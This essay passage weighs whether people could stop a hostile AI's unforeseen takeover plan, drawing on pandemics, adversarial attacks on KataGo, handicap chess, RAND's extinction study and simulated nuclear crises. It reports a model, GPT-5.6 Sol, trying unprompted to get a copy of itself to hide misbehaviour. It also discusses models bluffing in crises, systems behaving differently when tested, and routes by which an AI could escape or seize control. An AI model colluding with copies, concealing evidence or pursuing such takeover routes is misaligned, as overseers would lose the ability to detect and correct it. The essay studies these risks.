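OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol also tried, without being asked, to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR writes that it could become more worried if later models show much less of this behaviour, since they may only have learned to avoid being noticed.

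## Whether people could stop a plan they had not foreseen

Diaz claims that people can prevent the dangers they imagine, but no others. The history of disease includes dangers that people imagined but could not prevent, and others that they prevented without having imagined them.

In October 2019, officials and business leaders met in New York to rehearse their response to a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. COVID-19 broke out about two months later. Epidemiologists had been warning of something similar for years. But masks, laboratories and spare hospital beds cost money every year, and pandemics are rare enough that any government can hope the next one will come after it leaves office. Foresight did help with vaccines, which were ready within a year partly because researchers had already studied related coronaviruses.

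If no government has paid to prevent a plan that experts have described in detail, that plan could therefore serve an attacker as well as one that nobody has imagined.

People have also long defended themselves without foresight. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began making travellers from places with plague wait a month before entering. Nobody would identify the bacterium that causes plague for another five centuries. Quarantine can work without that knowledge because a contagious disease can reach a new place only if something carries it there.

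### Defences that do not depend on the plan

Other defences rely on equally general facts. A hospital that keeps a copy of its records offline can restore them after a fire, a software fault or a kind of attack that no one has seen before. Every nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so guarding those materials obstructs every design, including those the guards have never heard of.

Redundancy means having several of something when one would do. If a hospital keeps three copies of its records, and each has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. But if one administrator's password can delete all three, anyone who steals it can destroy the records as easily as if there were only one copy.

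General defences are weaker against an intelligent opponent than against accidents such as fires, because a capable planner would look for ways around them. It would look for passwords, materials that nobody guards, and diseases that spread before anyone feels ill.

They still help, because looking for gaps is risky. Suppose each attempt to get past a defence succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker, who is then stopped. If the attacker keeps trying, then:

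chance of getting through before being caught = s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

If 5% of attempts succeed and defenders notice a tenth of the failures, the attacker succeeds before being noticed 34% of the time. If defenders notice half of the failures, that falls to under 10%. They only need to recognise that something is wrong, even if they can't predict what the attacker will try next. But if half of the attempts succeed, the attacker gets through two times in three even when defenders notice half of the failures. Noticing failures therefore protects people best against a planner that has to learn by trial and error.

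### KataGo's blind spot

A strong planner may also have a weakness that its opponents can find. KataGo, a Go program far better than any human, had one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check what that copy would do in any position.

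Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, but only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. After they restricted when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained another adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo was set to 4,096 "visits" (roughly, positions examined) per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

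The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Human amateurs can beat the adversary, which plays ordinary Go badly, yet the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. This complicates Yudkowsky's argument that we can expect the stronger player to win without knowing how it will win, because it shows that players cannot always be ranked in a single order of strength.

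One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to copy its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several leading Go programs.

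KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after more training it found a variation that worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later repairs, including one in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows the win rates of adversaries trained against each version.

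| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Repaired, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Repaired further, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Repaired further, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo is harder to beat when it searches more, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the repairs helped without removing the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and it was vulnerable to the same trick. Humans could defend about equally well against all the variations in the ring that caused KataGo to make mistakes.

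A superhuman system may still have a simple weakness. But the adversary that beat the Go program could practise on a copy of it that never learned from its defeats, and people might not have that advantage against a hostile AI. A more general system that lost a ring of stones might work out why and avoid rings in future. Wang and colleagues also say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

But being general has not protected AI systems so far. Tseng and colleagues point out that language models also fail badly when someone designs inputs to mislead them. A hostile system could use the adversary's method, practising against copies of the software people rely on for defence.

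### Chess without a rook

Chess gives a rough measure of how far skill could make up for humanity's head start in resources, because a strong player can start with a piece missing. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs versions of the program Leela Chess Zero that specialise in playing this way.

Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, lost 14–2 to the chess engine Leela in 2025 even though Leela played without a knight, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura also lost when Leela played without a rook, and drew a match in which it played without its queen. These games were very fast. The table compares them with other matches, including some slower ones.

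| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes per player | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Faster still | Drew |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | A few minutes | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Strong players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
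| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes | Lost the match |

The figures for the top 50 and for Jerusalem come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and Benjamin's victory from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that Leela played Benjamin almost instantly and with a limit on how far it could search. A stronger set-up might therefore have done better.

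The players in Jerusalem were much weaker than Nakamura, which makes it hard to see from the table how much the extra time helped. After allowing for their ratings, Leela Chess Zero estimates that playing slowly was worth about 600 rating points to the humans. In the usual chess rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 600 points above an opponent is expected to score 97% of the available points. By the same source's estimate, a player would need a rating of about 2,400 to break even in slow games against the chess engine Leela when Leela starts without a rook. Many professionals are rated higher than that.

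The size of the human player's advantage matters too. In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games. Several grandmasters failed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

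Leela wins these games by making them complicated. Sadler, another grandmaster, writes that keeping up the tension matters much more at a handicap than playing the best moves, even if that means giving away more material. The people who won in Jerusalem instead steered their games towards simple endings in which the extra rook decided the result. They also had to play very accurately, as nobody won with an accuracy score below 97% and some players lost with scores above 90%.

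If the comparison holds, people with a large lead in resources should slow things down and avoid complicated situations. An AI system that could force quick decisions would be more dangerous than one that had to wait while people deliberated. Skill is also not enough without resources, since even a perfect chess player cannot win with only a king.

But nobody can measure humanity's lead over a hostile AI system the way they can measure a chess handicap. Chess, like Go, has fixed rules and no hidden information, whereas a hostile system might conceal how much money or computing power it had, or gain more before the contest began, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Leela's versions for handicap chess had also played more than a million games by December 2025, but a system planning its first takeover would not have had such practice.

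### RAND's search for an extinction plan

In 2025 researchers at the think tank RAND tried to describe a plan by which AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

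They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a different conclusion for each:

- For nuclear war, the researchers found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction.
- For disease, they could not determine whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out.
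- Deliberate warming was a true extinction threat and might disprove their hypothesis, although it was unclear what part AI would play.

The main obstacle to a plan against humanity is that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A catastrophe could kill most of them and still leave enough to recover, and isolated communities would probably cut themselves off once they heard about a deadly disease. The AI would also depend on power stations and data centres that would stop working without staff.

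The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

The four conditions probably aren't independent. A system able to deceive its operators for years might well use the same abilities to gain control of machinery, and someone who gave it the goal might also help with the rest. So if each condition had a 50% chance of being present, all four would probably be present more often than the roughly 6% of the time expected if they were independent.

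The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that nothing would confine an advanced AI to these three routes. Diaz made the same point, and it is a fair criticism of the method, because researchers can't examine a scenario they haven't thought of. When a commenter asked for a concrete alternative, the Observatory said that an AI in control of a population could order some people to kill the others.

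But some of the obstacles RAND identified apply to any plan to kill everyone, however strange. The AI would have to reach isolated communities and keep running afterward without human workers.

The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control without killing everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. The German army was already fighting inside the Netherlands by then, so the bombing alone was not enough. Still, conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. An AI that kept people alive to run its power stations would avoid both obstacles above and could take its time over whatever it did next.

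RAND's study is therefore fairly reassuring about sudden extinction but much less informative about a loss of control. Vermeer's recommendations include having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that warm the planet most and watching more closely for pandemics. All three would also help against human attackers, and the first and third would help against accidents or natural outbreaks.

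### Bluffing in simulated crises

A hostile planner would need to be able to deceive its opponents and anticipate what they will do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested both abilities by having language models lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose what to do. Both sides moved at the same time.

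Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time when little was at stake, which earned its rivals' trust. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne says the models attempted deception spontaneously. "Spontaneously" may be too strong, because the game required a public statement and a secret action on every turn, which made lying an obvious option.

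The models were fairly good at predicting each other in games without a deadline. Each action had a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and Claude's predictions in those games were off by an average of 85 points.

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all four against the other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign, which escalated to all-out war through a random accident built into the game. Gemini had predicted that it would use only conventional forces. In another game, Gemini raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding a real attack, but still failed to predict the attack.

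A system's good behaviour when it has little to lose is thus weak evidence of what it will do when it is about to lose. People who rely on a long record of restraint could make Gemini's mistake. But a hostile planner might be equally slow to notice a change in its human opponents' behaviour, which could work in their favour.

None of Payne's players was human. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. Payne also describes an earlier study, by Lamparth and colleagues, that compared models with people. The models, from 2024 or earlier, were more aggressive than national security experts and could not properly account for differences between opponents. GPT-5.2 and Payne's other players seem considerably better at accounting for those differences.

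### Defenders with AI

Barak and Edelman expect defenders to have AI tools. These could search hospitals, banks and power stations for faults before an attacker did, and check for suspicious activity faster than any human guard could. That would reduce the kind of disadvantage people have in fast chess.

Defenders could also have better chances to practise. A developer that keeps a copy of a dangerous system can test it repeatedly, much as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, whereas the system can't practise on a copy of human society. This advantage shrinks if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, and may disappear if the system escapes and goes on learning.

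The pessimistic view is that attacking takes fewer resources than defending. After nine rounds of repair to KataGo, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the repaired program. The adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, though it did worse when KataGo searched more. Defenders' tools may also share an attacker's blind spots if both come from the same model, and Karnofsky worries that the tools might help the attacker instead.

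People also have to fix the faults they find. A company can sometimes repair its software within hours, and AI tools could make this faster, so defenders may well keep pace there. But vaccines need factories and trials, and a new power station takes years to build. If AI speeds up the discovery of weaknesses more than it speeds up slower work like this, people could know about more dangers and still be unprepared for most of them, as they were for COVID-19.
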